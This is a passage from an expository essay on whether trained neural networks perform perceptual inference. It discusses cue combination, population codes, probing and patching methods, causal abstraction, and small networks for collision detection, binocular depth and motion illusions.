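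Where the inverse is more complicated, the one-pass answer is usually only approximate. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) compare it to clothes bought off the rack, which fit less well than tailored ones. Researchers call the resulting error the amortisation gap. A system can narrow this gap by refining the one-pass answer. Peters and colleagues expect refinement to help most with unfamiliar scenes and noisy or partly hidden images. This suggests looking for Helmholtz's kind of inference in a network's later steps and on difficult images, since the first pass over an easy image may be entirely discriminative.

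### Combining two cues

Cue combination is the standard test case because the right answer is easy to calculate. A cue is one source of evidence about a quantity, such as sight or touch for the size of an object. Suppose one cue reads 10 with a variance of 1, another reads 15 with a variance of 4, their errors are independent and normally distributed, and the prior is flat. The best estimate weights each cue in proportion to its reliability, which is one divided by its variance. The reliabilities here are 1 and 0.25, so the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11.

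One linear unit with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 does this perfectly, and we can describe it without saying that it represents how reliable the cues are. If the variances are swapped, the right answer becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 14, but the unit still outputs 11. Its average squared error is then 2.6, while the lowest possible is 0.8.

If the two situations are equally common, a fixed unit does best by weighting the cues equally, which gives an error of 1.25 in both. Training can therefore lower the loss further only if how the network uses each cue depends on that cue's current reliability. Theory requires this dependence but does not determine whether the network represents reliability as a separate quantity.

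### Reliability in a population code

In the brain, the activity that represents a cue may also convey how reliable the cue is. Many nerve cells together represent a quantity such as an object's position, forming a population code. Each cell fires most for its preferred value and less for values farther away. Firing is noisy, so the same stimulus produces a different pattern each time, and any given pattern could have come from several stimuli.

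Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) showed that this noise can make optimal combination simple. Suppose the noise is Poisson, meaning that the variance of a neuron's spike count equals its mean, and the neurons' preferred values cover the range evenly. Each spike from a given neuron then adds a fixed amount to the log likelihood of each possible stimulus. Adding the spike counts of two populations, neuron by neuron, therefore adds their log likelihoods. This multiplies the likelihoods, which is the correct way to combine independent cues.

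In the earlier example, if the neurons' response curves have a variance of 40, the estimate from n spikes has a variance of 40/n. The first cue produces 40 spikes, from neurons whose preferred values average 10, and the second produces 10 spikes, from neurons whose preferred values average 15. The pooled average is (40 × 10 + 10 × 15)/50 = 11. A clearer signal produces more spikes, so swapping the cues' reliabilities swaps their spike counts, and the pooled average becomes 14.

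| Situation | First cue (reads 10) | Second cue (reads 15) | Best estimate | Fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Pooled spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Variance 1, 40 spikes | Variance 4, 10 spikes | 11 | 11 | 550/50 = 11 |
| Swapped | Variance 4, 10 spikes | Variance 1, 40 spikes | 14 | 11 | 700/50 = 14 |

A follower of Gibson could compare this with tau. The answer is a ratio of two sums over the incoming spikes, just as the time to contact is a ratio of two properties of the light, and the calculation uses no premise about reliability. A follower of Helmholtz could reply that the total spike count measures reliability and determines how much each cue counts. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic. Evidence that the network also uses the total for something else, such as setting the weight of a third cue, would favour the second description.

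*The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) sets out the conditions the scheme depends on. Factors other than the stimulus, such as image contrast, must raise the mean and variance of the responses in proportion, and a change in the stimulus must shift the pattern of activity without changing its shape. Real neurons meet these conditions only roughly. For example, the ratio of variance to mean can change when a stimulus appears. Experiments have confirmed that simple weighted sums can read out a stimulus when contrast varies, but theoretical work suggests that such sums could easily fail when a more realistic mixture of factors varies.

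### Generic networks trained only on answers

Earlier models of probabilistic population codes were partly or wholly built by hand. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) asked whether ordinary networks would learn probabilistic inference when given only the true value or correct label as feedback, with no information about probabilities. They trained networks on nine tasks from perceptual psychology, including combining cues, finding a target among distractors and deciding whether two signals have a common cause. In most tasks, the noisy activity of 50 input units represented each cue, and the network had 200 hidden units between its input and output, which set negative totals to zero. The strength of the input, and therefore its reliability, varied from trial to trial.

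The networks performed close to optimally on all the tasks. Models that ignored reliability did much worse, except in one task where the best rule does not depend on it. In one cue-combination test, the researchers trained a network on only 50 examples, in which both cues were equally strong, then tested it with either cue up to five times stronger than the other. The network correctly gave more weight to the stronger cue, and its error was 10.9% above the optimum. The test changed the reliability of the evidence but not the prior, so it only partly checks whether the parts of a Bayesian calculation are separate.

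The networks were also small, and the number of hidden units needed for a given accuracy grew more slowly than the number of input units. In the least favourable task it grew roughly as the 0.56th power of the number of inputs, so ten times as many inputs needed about 3.6 times as many hidden units. The hand-built designs for that task would have needed about a hundred times as many. Orhan and Ma attribute the slow growth to the tasks, whose solutions are smooth functions of a few weighted sums of the input. In cue combination, for example, the preference-weighted sum and the total are enough.

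Squared error rewards only the posterior mean, so Orhan and Ma also tested whether the hidden layer represented the width of the posterior. They froze the hidden layer of a two-cue network, attached it to a larger network with a third cue and trained only the new connections. The mean alone is not enough for this task. If the first two cues give an estimate of 11 and the third gives 20 with a variance of 0.8, the best answer is 15.5 when the first estimate also has a variance of 0.8, but 18.2 when its variance is 3.2. The combined network was close to optimal, and Orhan and Ma concluded that the frozen layer represented uncertainty.

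In a 2016 preprint, Orhan and Ma found that the way their networks represented uncertainty depended on the task and the readout. In tasks where the answer does not depend on the overall strength of the input, stronger input silenced more hidden units and made the rest more active, so average activity stayed about the same and uncertainty was reflected in the number of active units. In other tasks, it was reflected in the average activity. Uncertainty also shifted to the average activity when they replaced the linear readout with one that divides by total activity.

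Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, found a flaw in the three-cue test. A "copycat" network whose hidden layer just copies its input would also pass, because the input contains everything needed to work out the posterior. They call this mistake the readout fallacy. By the same reasoning, one could read a posterior out of the light receptors in the eye and conclude that the eye performs Bayesian inference.

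They proposed a stricter standard: the posterior should be recoverable from a layer that represents it, and the layer should have discarded the details of the input that do not affect the posterior. In the pooled-spikes example, 40 spikes at 10 and 10 at 15 have the same sum and total as 50 spikes at 11, so a layer that kept only the posterior would represent both the same way. Kalburge and Lengyel trained the same kinds of network, then trained one probe (a small model that reads information out of a network's activations) to recover the posterior and another to reconstruct the input. The posterior was recoverable, but the input was about as easy to reconstruct from these networks as from the copycat. In some tests on reliabilities outside the training range, the cue-combination network discarded part of its input, but it resembled a model that gets the mean right and assumes the same uncertainty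 on every trial.

One objection to this standard is that the networks, with 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, had room to keep everything, and nothing in the training encouraged them to discard it. A network might compute a posterior and keep the raw input beside it. Kalburge and Lengyel allowed for this by checking whether a linear probe could recover the posterior. In cue combination it could, but it could also do so from the copycat. In the task of adding two quantities, the linear probe fell short of a more powerful one by about as much in trained networks as in untrained ones. Their recurrent networks, which had to track a changing quantity, did not form such representations either, even with only five hidden units. On this evidence, near-optimal answers and successful reuse of a layer do not establish that a network represents the posterior, since it might use a simpler intermediate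 variable, such as the total activity.

### When cues are informative only together

Adding up evidence works for the cues so far because each is informative alone. Ghosh, Béna and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, studied cases where adding up evidence fails. Suppose a moving animal gives signals through sight and sound at three successive moments. Sight indicates left, right, then nothing, while sound indicates left, nothing, then right. A running total is tied at two signals for each direction, even though the two senses agree only once, on left.

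Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on trials in which neither sense was informative alone, as here. Networks that processed the senses separately and then added the results scored 50.4%, no better than guessing. Networks with an intermediate layer that received both senses scored 96.0%. On traditional tasks, where adding is optimal, the extra layer made little difference (93.4% with it and 93.9% without).

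They also derived the best rule for a predator whose prey gives signals only at some moments. If x senses indicate a direction at one moment, the evidence for that direction is, up to a constant,

log(1 + b·exp(c·x))

where b and c depend on how often the prey gives signals and how dependable they are. The 1 covers the possibility that the prey gave no signal at that moment, and the other term covers the possibility that it did. With b = 0.1 and c = 2, the evidence is 0.10 for no senses, 0.55 for one and 1.87 for two. In the example, left scores 1.87 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 2.07 and right scores 0.10 + 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.20, so left wins.

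Across 2,836 versions of the predator's task, the best rule's median advantage over simple addition was only 0.73 percentage points, but the largest was 13.7. The advantage was greatest when signals were rare and dependable. When signals are constant, simple addition is the best rule, which helps to explain why earlier experiments found that addition was enough.

The formula includes a hidden variable for whether the prey gave a signal at that moment. A network needs no unit for this variable, only units that add the input from the two senses and respond disproportionately when the senses agree. Ghosh and colleagues found that several different response curves worked equally well. An optimal rule may therefore contain a hidden variable that the network following it never represents.

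### What depth and repetition add

The networks discussed so far have few layers. A recurrent network, whose connections form loops, can apply the same weights repeatedly and so carry out many steps with few units. Unrolling it for a fixed number of steps gives an equivalent feedforward network (one without loops), with a separate copy of the layers for each step.

The equivalence also holds for some networks not designed as recurrent. Residual networks are deep image-recognition networks in which each block of layers adds a correction to the activity it receives. Liao and Poggio (2016) observed in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* that a residual network whose blocks all have the same weights is exactly a shallow recurrent network run for many steps. The recurrent version performed about as well as the ordinary residual network with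 orders of magnitude fewer weights.

Loops alone are therefore no sign of inference, but they do affect how much space and time a network needs. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that an animal's brain may have room for a recurrent network but not for its unrolled equivalent. Their example is tracing a contour made of short edges. If each edge can continue in three ways, a contour of ten edges can take 3⁹ = 19,683 shapes from a given starting edge. A network could store a template for each shape, or it could store one local rule about which edges go together and apply it nine times. The rule needs much less storage but takes more time.

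A recurrent network can also vary how long it computes. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a model by Spoerer and colleagues that stops once it is confident enough about an image, so it spends less time on easy images than on hard ones. By changing the required confidence, the researchers could match the accuracy of several feedforward networks of different sizes with this one model, using about the same average amount of computation. Unrolling a recurrent network that processes a continuing stream of observations, as in tracking a moving object, would require more and more layers.

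If a network applies the same rule at every step, each step's output has to be in a form that the next step can use, such as an improved guess. This is one point in favour of inference stages, but the guess need not be a fact about the scene that a person would recognise, and the rule need not predict the image from it.

The number of layers in a network is also a poor guide to the number of steps in the problem it solves. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied transformers, the networks behind most language models, on tasks that seem to need one step per input. One such task is to work out whether a light ends up on after eight moments, at each of which someone either pressed the switch or did not. The obvious method is to track the light through each moment, which takes eight steps. A faster method is to work out whether each pair of moments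 changes the light, then each group of four, then all eight, which takes three rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can exactly reproduce any process with a fixed number of possible states using far fewer layers than steps. They also found that ordinary training leads to such shortcuts, though the shortcuts can be brittle.

Both methods always give the same final state of the light, but they compute different intermediate facts. Only the first computes whether the light was on after the fifth moment, so a search for that fact would miss the second method's intermediate variables.

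A deep network may have real stages even if a shallow network can give the same answers. The shallow network shows only that the stages are unnecessary for those answers, not how the deep network produces them. Similarly, a planimeter gives a rectangle's area by tracing its outline, but someone with a ruler may still find the area by measuring the sides and multiplying them.

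## What probes and interventions can establish

Most of the evidence about what trained networks represent comes from probes and interventions. Researchers use a probe to read a variable out of a network's activations, and an intervention to change the activations and see how this affects the answer.

### The linear probe

Suppose a layer has n units, with activations h₁ to hₙ on some image. A linear probe estimates a variable z, such as an object's distance, as a weighted sum:

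ẑ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

A researcher runs the network on many images whose distances are known and records the activations. The researcher then fits the probe's weights and constant to bring its estimates ẑ as close as possible to the true distances, and tests the probe on new images. The network's own weights do not change.

A unit in the next layer also computes a weighted sum of these activations, so with suitable weights it could obtain in one step anything a linear probe can read. Showing that a linear probe can read a variable is therefore more informative than showing that the layer contains information about it. For example, suppose two units are each either 0 or 1, and the variable is whether they are equal. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant c would need higher totals for (0,0) and (1,1) than for (0,1) and (1,0). But the first two totals add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c,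 and so do the other two, so no weights will work. The layer contains the information, but a single unit in the next layer could not obtain it from a weighted sum.

A variable can be available to later units without any of them using it. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, where a is the time to contact and b is the object's brightness, and the network's output is ½h₁ + ½h₂, which equals a. If a is 3 and b is 2, the activations are 5 and 1 and the output is 3. A probe with weights of ½ and −½ gives the correct value of b on every input, in this case 2. If a researcher deletes b by replacing both activations with their average, 3, the probe gives 0 but the output is still 3. Deleting a instead leaves activations of 2 and −2, and the output drops to 0. The layer carries information about both variables but represents only a, because only a affects the output.

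Silencing a unit is different from deleting a variable. If the researcher sets h₁ to 0, the output changes from 3 to ½, and someone who had noticed that h₁ rises with brightness might wrongly conclude that the network uses brightness.

### Controls for probes

A powerful probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only memorise these tags because they are unrelated to grammar. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

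A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

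Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about a random task. This doubt is reasonable because any representation that identifies a word contains the information a probe needs to look up that word's random tag.

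Researchers still use such controls, but adapt them to the shortcuts available in each case. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a language model's written-out reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

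Even a selective probe shows only that information is present in the activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider probes good enough for detection, such as flagging when a model is about to misbehave. To learn whether the model uses the information, they recommend intervening. One way is to add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

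Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face. It used a method based on waves, which researchers understood only afterwards, instead of adding and carrying as people would. A probe for the carried digit could have missed the network's method.

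### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a unit, a layer or a direction in activation space, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. If the answer doesn't change, the network may not have been using what was removed, as with brightness above, or it may have had another copy of the same information. For example, if two units both carry a and the output is the larger of the two, deleting either one changes nothing. Barez and colleagues warn that large networks often store and process information redundantly.

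Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copy part of its internal state from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers finish the calculation. For example, each input might show an approaching object 1 m wide. The base object is 20 m away and moving at 10 m/s, so it will arrive in 2 seconds. The source object is 60 m away and moving at 15 m/s, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. Suppose a probe has found a state that tracks distance, and researchers copy this state from the source run into the base run.

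| What the copied state does in the network | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| Carries distance, which later layers divide by speed | 60/10 = 6 s |
| Carries visual angle, which later layers divide by its growth rate | 0.0167/0.025 = 0.67 s |
| Carries the time to contact | 4 s |
| Carries distance, which later layers ignore | 2 s |

An answer of 6 seconds would be striking because neither input gives it. It comes from combining one object's distance with the other's speed.

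Patching can also produce an effect that never occurs in the network's normal operation. Suppose h₁ tracks brightness but has no connection to the output, and the output equals h₂, which is normally always 0. The activations (h₁, h₂) are (0, 0) on the base input and (4, 0) on the source input. Patching only the direction in which both units increase equally copies the source state's component along that direction, which is (2, 2). The output changes to 2, as though the network used brightness, but only because the patch has activated a pathway that is otherwise idle. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful intervention as evidence of causal influence, but not as a complete explanation. Patching h₁ alone would have exposed the mistake here, because the output would have stayed at 0.

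### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends patching from single variables to whole algorithms. Researchers write down an algorithm with intermediate variables, match each variable to part of the network's state, and check whether swapping a variable's value has the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives two pairs of items and must output yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One candidate algorithm determines whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so the answer is yes, but the first pair doesn't match in the source input. Copying the result for the first pair from source to base changes the algorithm's answer to no. If the network follows the algorithm, copying the corresponding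 part of its state should also change its answer to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers also need an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations to new coordinates. In the brightness example, the map would turn h₁ and h₂ into their average, a, and half their difference, b. Researchers can then swap one coordinate and convert back. The standard method trains the map so that the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

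The maps are usually linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, under certain conditions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each possible answer, every layer has a state that leads to it. If no information is lost, a layer's state identifies the input exactly. A flexible enough map can then in effect look up the inputs involved in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and choose a state that makes the later layers give that answer.

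Experiments show that training can find maps that match a network's internal states to a two-step algorithm. With linear maps, the match was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

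They found the same in language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With nonlinear maps, they could perfectly match an algorithm for this task to untrained models of every size they tried. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most powerful map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. The linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

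This resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's trivialisation problem. If any map is allowed, saying that a network implements an algorithm rules nothing out. But the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers will find one that works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that had not appeared in its training, the map did badly.

They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Linear maps are not a complete safeguard, because theirs sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, a sign that the maps had learned some of the task themselves. A match is more convincing if it also holds for new kinds of input and fails in an untrained network.

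### Who does the decoding

The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the vocabulary of codes altogether, arguing in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) that a neural code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's activity does not carry. The collision detector, for example, tracks distance when every object is 1 m wide but stops tracking it when widths vary. Replying to commentators in *Neural coding* (2019), Brette adds that "decode" literally describes what the experimenter does, and that the brain does not turn its activity back into the properties of a stimulus. A code also needs a reader who already knows what the symbols stand for, which brings back the problem of the homunculus.

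Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use experiments to argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. In one brain-scanning study, a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5, an area that specialises in motion. Decoding can also miss information that is present. Scans of monkeys' face-selective areas did not reveal whose face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single cells there showed strong signals for identity.

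Ritchie and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour from an area's activity also doesn't show that the brain uses the information in that area, because that information may merely correlate with the information the brain uses. They want a psychologically plausible model that links the structure of the activity to behaviour. Their example is the finding that people categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lies farther from the boundary between the categories.

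In artificial networks, researchers can test directly whether later layers use a representation. Later layers use a number as a representation of distance if changing it affects the answer as a change in distance would, even if they never reconstruct the distance. Patching can show whether it has this effect. Use also distinguishes representations from mere correlations. Brette discusses heart cells, whose firing rate rises with running speed. If nothing in the body relies on that rate to keep track of speed, the cells do not represent speed, however well an experimenter can decode speed from their firing.

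Brette's objection is stronger against the names researchers give to internal states. His blog post *The machine learning analogy of perception* considers an animal that locates a sound by the delay between its ears. An experimenter would describe the result as an angle, but Brette thinks the animal infers how the delay would change if it turned its head. Patching can rule out some names, as the table above shows for distance and visual angle, but a name remains a hypothesis as long as some other quantity would predict the same answers. The wrong name can easily fit. In a simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, a decoder recovered numbers stored in binary by using features of their decimal form.

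### Testing for an inference stage

A probe can find candidates for intermediate variables. If distance becomes readable in the third layer and time to contact only in the fifth, that is a reason to test whether the network derives time to contact from distance, though the order alone doesn't prove it. The 6-second answer in the patching example would be much better evidence, because the network must combine a distance with a separately represented speed to produce it. If a linear probe failed to find distance, that would be only weak evidence against an inference stage, because later layers might recover distance in several steps.

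Priors are harder to probe. A network that assumes light comes from above does so for every image, so a probe has no variation to fit. Researchers could instead train some networks on scenes lit from above and others on scenes lit from below, look for an internal difference between them, and patch it from one network into another that started from the same weights. If the difference is the prior, the patched network should classify bumps as hollows and otherwise behave as before.

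To test whether a network's representations of shadow and dark paint suppress each other as rival explanations, researchers would need probes to find the two states and an intervention to strengthen one of them. They would also have to check that the network's answer about the paint changes along with the probe's readout, since later layers might not use the state that the probe reads.

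## Networks trained on one perceptual task

Probes and interventions are easiest to use on a small network that learns one judgement, such as whether an object will hit the viewer. Researchers can inspect all of its weights and compare its units with the nerve cells that do the same job in animals. Several groups have trained such networks, and their results show that some intermediate facts are less necessary than theorists had supposed.

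### Collisions without distance

Fruit flies have more than 200 LPLC2 nerve cells, which respond to approaching objects and pass their signals to the giant fibres, the cells that trigger the escape jump. In *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features of visual loom-selective neurons*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect collisions from a map of movement, which a standard formula calculates from the image. For each point on a 12 × 12 grid, the map gives the amount of upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion. Up to 256 units receive these signals, all with the same weights but facing in different directions. The network adds up their activations and converts the total into a probability of collision. Training adjusted only 58 numbers. The examples were simulated spheres that hit the fly, missed it or moved away, and scenes that rotated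 around it, each labelled only "hit" or "not a hit".

The edges of an object on a collision course spread outwards in all directions, while opposite edges of an object that will miss can move the same way. Suppose a simplified unit gives rightward motion a weight of +1 in the right half of its view and −1 in the left half, and does the reverse for leftward motion. If a sphere comes straight at it, the right edge moves right and the left edge moves left, so each contributes +1 and the total is 2. If the sphere drifts past and both edges move right, they contribute +1 and −1, and the total is 0.

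Many training runs produced these outward units, whose weights resemble the branch layout of real LPLC2 cells. Other runs produced inward units, which respond to motion towards the centre of their view. Inward units can still detect collisions, because an object approaching from the side has a leading edge that moves inwards. A single inward unit did better than a single outward one because more simulated collisions came from the side than from straight ahead. With 32 or more units, both kinds of network were almost perfect. The task and architecture alone therefore did not determine the units' tuning.

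The outward units' responses also followed the object's angular size more closely than its angular speed, as those of LPLC2 cells do, although nobody trained them to do this and the input contains only motion. Zhou and colleagues offer two reasons. Size and speed rise together as an object approaches, and a larger image has a longer moving outline, which activates more motion signals. A researcher recording from such a unit might conclude that it measures size, although it only adds up motion signals.

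Zhou and colleagues call collision detection an inference problem, which it is in the broad sense that the network estimates a hidden fact. However, the network never divides a distance by a speed. It does not need to compute the ratio tau either, because it was trained to predict whether a collision would happen, not when. A probe might still read out distance from units that track angular size, because every colliding sphere had the same radius, even though the rest of the network only sums those units.

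### Depth without matched features

Seeing depth with two eyes is a more demanding test because the standard theory specifies an intermediate step. A point in the scene projects to slightly different places on the two retinas, and this displacement, called binocular disparity, depends on the point's depth. Theorists have usually assumed that the brain must solve the correspondence problem, finding which features in the two eyes' images match, before it can calculate depth from the disparity.

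Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, trained a network to classify pairs of small image patches as near or far. The pairs came from photographs of natural scenes with known depths. The network has one layer with 28 types of unit, followed by two output units. Each of the 28 types has one pattern of weights for the left eye's image and another for the right eye's. The network classified 99.23% of new patches correctly.

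If the network worked by matching, most units should look for the same pattern at different positions in the two eyes. Only 3 of the 28 did so. The others looked for patterns that differed between the eyes, which no single feature of the scene would produce. Goncalves and Welchman argue that these units supply evidence about which depths are unlikely, and they found a simple rule for how the output units use them. An output unit's weight for a given unit is roughly proportional to how well that unit's two patterns match when one of them is shifted by the output unit's preferred displacement (the correlation was about 0.9). They turned this into a formula for the log likelihood of a displacement δ:

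log L(δ) = r₁c₁(δ) + r₂c₂(δ) + … + rₙcₙ(δ)

Here rᵢ is the activation of unit i, and cᵢ(δ) is the match between its left-eye and right-eye weights at displacement δ. Suppose a unit's weights are (0, 1, −1, 0) for the left eye and (0, −1, 1, 0) for the right. At zero displacement, multiplying the weights position by position and adding the products gives −2. Shifting one pattern by a pixel in either direction gives +1. If the unit's activation is 3, it adds −6 to the log likelihood of zero displacement and +3 to that of a one-pixel displacement. The unit would respond strongly when a bright spot in one eye lines up with a dark spot in the other, and such a mismatch is evidence against zero displacement.

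Two tests support this account. Goncalves and Welchman deleted the seven types of unit whose patterns were most alike in the two eyes, and the network still correctly classified 99.97% of random-dot test patterns. Deleting seven types at random usually lowered accuracy, and only 3.8% of random deletions left it above 99.97%. They also showed the network dot patterns in which every bright dot in one eye corresponded to a dark dot in the other. It was right only 8.83% of the time, much worse than guessing, because the units that signal unlikely depths became more active and suppressed the correct answer. Many cells in the primary visual cortex also reverse their preferences for such patterns.

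The network resembles the cortex partly because Goncalves and Welchman set its initial weights to striped patches much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex prefer. The patches started out identical for the two eyes, however, so the mismatches between them came from training.

This result counts against the idea that a perceiver must represent matched features to see depth, at least when the task is only to tell near from far. It is less clear whether the network performs inference. It adds evidence for and against each displacement, as a Bayesian perceiver with a flat prior would, and as population codes do when they combine cues by adding spikes. But no part of the network represents a pair of matched points that another part uses to compute depth.

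### An apparent prior in the constants

People tend to see a faint moving pattern as slower than a bold one moving at the same speed. The usual Bayesian explanation is that the visual system has a prior favouring slow movement, because most things in the world move slowly or not at all. A faint pattern provides weak evidence, so the prior has more influence.

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, found the same illusion in a network called MotionNet. Its input is six frames of a small patch of a photograph sliding in one of eight directions at one of eight speeds. It has a layer of 128 filters, each covering a few pixels over the six frames, and 64 output units, one for each combination of direction and speed. It chose the right combination about 80% of the time, compared with 1.56% for guessing. The filters started as random noise and came to resemble the moving striped patterns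 that cells in the primary visual cortex prefer. When two striped patterns overlapped to form a moving plaid, the filters responded to the stripes, much like cells in the primary visual cortex, and the output units responded to the motion of the whole, much like cells in a later motion area called MT.

All eight speeds were equally common in the training examples, so the network could not have learned that slow movement is more common. Rideaux and Welchman traced the illusion to the constants that the units add to their weighted sums, which were higher for units tuned to slow speeds. Lowering the contrast shrinks the weighted sums but not the constants. Suppose a fast-moving pattern has contrast c, and the total for "fast" is 4c while the total for "slow" is 2c + 0.5. At full contrast (c = 1), the totals are 4 and 2.5, so the network classifies the pattern as fast. At a contrast of 0.2, they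 are 0.8 and 0.9, so it classifies the pattern as slow.

The constants favour slow speeds because neighbouring points in natural images tend to be similar in brightness. An image that moves slowly therefore changes less at each pixel over the six frames than one that moves fast, so slower sequences have somewhat lower contrast when it is measured across both space and time. When Rideaux and Welchman altered the training images to reverse this relationship, the new network estimated higher speeds for faint patterns. They also trained one network mostly on slow speeds and another mostly on fast speeds, and both still estimated lower speeds for faint patterns.

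They then tested eight people with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. One test grating was faint, and another kept changing speed around an average. The changing speed made people's judgements less certain than low contrast did, so a general prior for slow movement should have made that grating look slower by at least as much, but only the faint grating looked reliably slower.

Rideaux and Welchman say that their account can still be put in Bayesian terms if the prior knowledge comes from a different source. One way is to keep the prior flat and put the link between contrast and speed into the likelihood. Suppose fast and slow sequences are equally common, but 60% of the slow ones and 40% of the fast ones have low contrast. A low-contrast sequence then has a 0.6 probability of being slow, so an ideal observer would lean towards "slow" without assuming that slow sequences are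 more common.

They also contrast the network, which adds a constant, with Bayesian models, which multiply a likelihood by a prior. This difference matters less than it seems, because MotionNet converts its totals into probabilities in a way that makes adding a constant equivalent to multiplying by a prior. The experiments that changed the training images provide stronger evidence, because they show that a constant that looks like a belief about how fast things move can have a different origin. The network's weights and constants embody the relationship between contrast and speed, and no separate state represents it. This is close to Orlandi's view of priors as biases.

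Rideaux and Welchman's follow-up, *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains using a neural network* (2021), explains another illusion in similar terms. In reverse-phi motion, a pattern switches between light and dark as it moves, and people see it going the wrong way. The network made the same mistake. It also overestimated the speed of slow reverse-phi motion and underestimated the speed of fast reverse-phi motion. Rideaux and Welchman trace the speed errors to the match between such stimuli and units tuned to the opposite direction. This explanation needs no mistaken premise, which is relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that inference best explains perceptual errors.

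### A decoder attached to a model fly

The output units of the networks above read the trained units in a single step. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) added a second network to read their model's trained units. They built the model of the fruit fly's motion pathways from a connectome, a map of which nerve cells connect to which. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Because the connectome fixes which neurons connect and roughly how strongly, only 734 parameters had to be trained, such as how quickly each type of cell responds.

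Lappalainen and colleagues played video to the fly model's light receptors and trained the model together with a decoder, a separate two-layer network that estimated optic flow from the activity of the model neurons. Optic flow, the training target, is the speed and direction of image motion at each point. The decoder received only the neurons' current activity and could not compare one moment with the next, so the fly model had to detect motion.

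They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with earlier recordings from real flies. Although they had used no recordings in training, the median prediction was right for all 32 cell types known to prefer either brightening or darkening. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to the direction of movement and that the cells feeding them do not. Models with the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted the preferences for brightening or darkening well, but predicting direction tuning required training.

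The decoder makes it hard to say what the tuning means for the network. Across the 50 versions, the cell type T4c preferred upward motion in some, as it does in flies, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. The average task errors for these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the two opposite tunings were almost equally good. A likely reason is that a decoder trained alongside the cells can learn to treat T4c activity as a sign of whichever direction the cells prefer.

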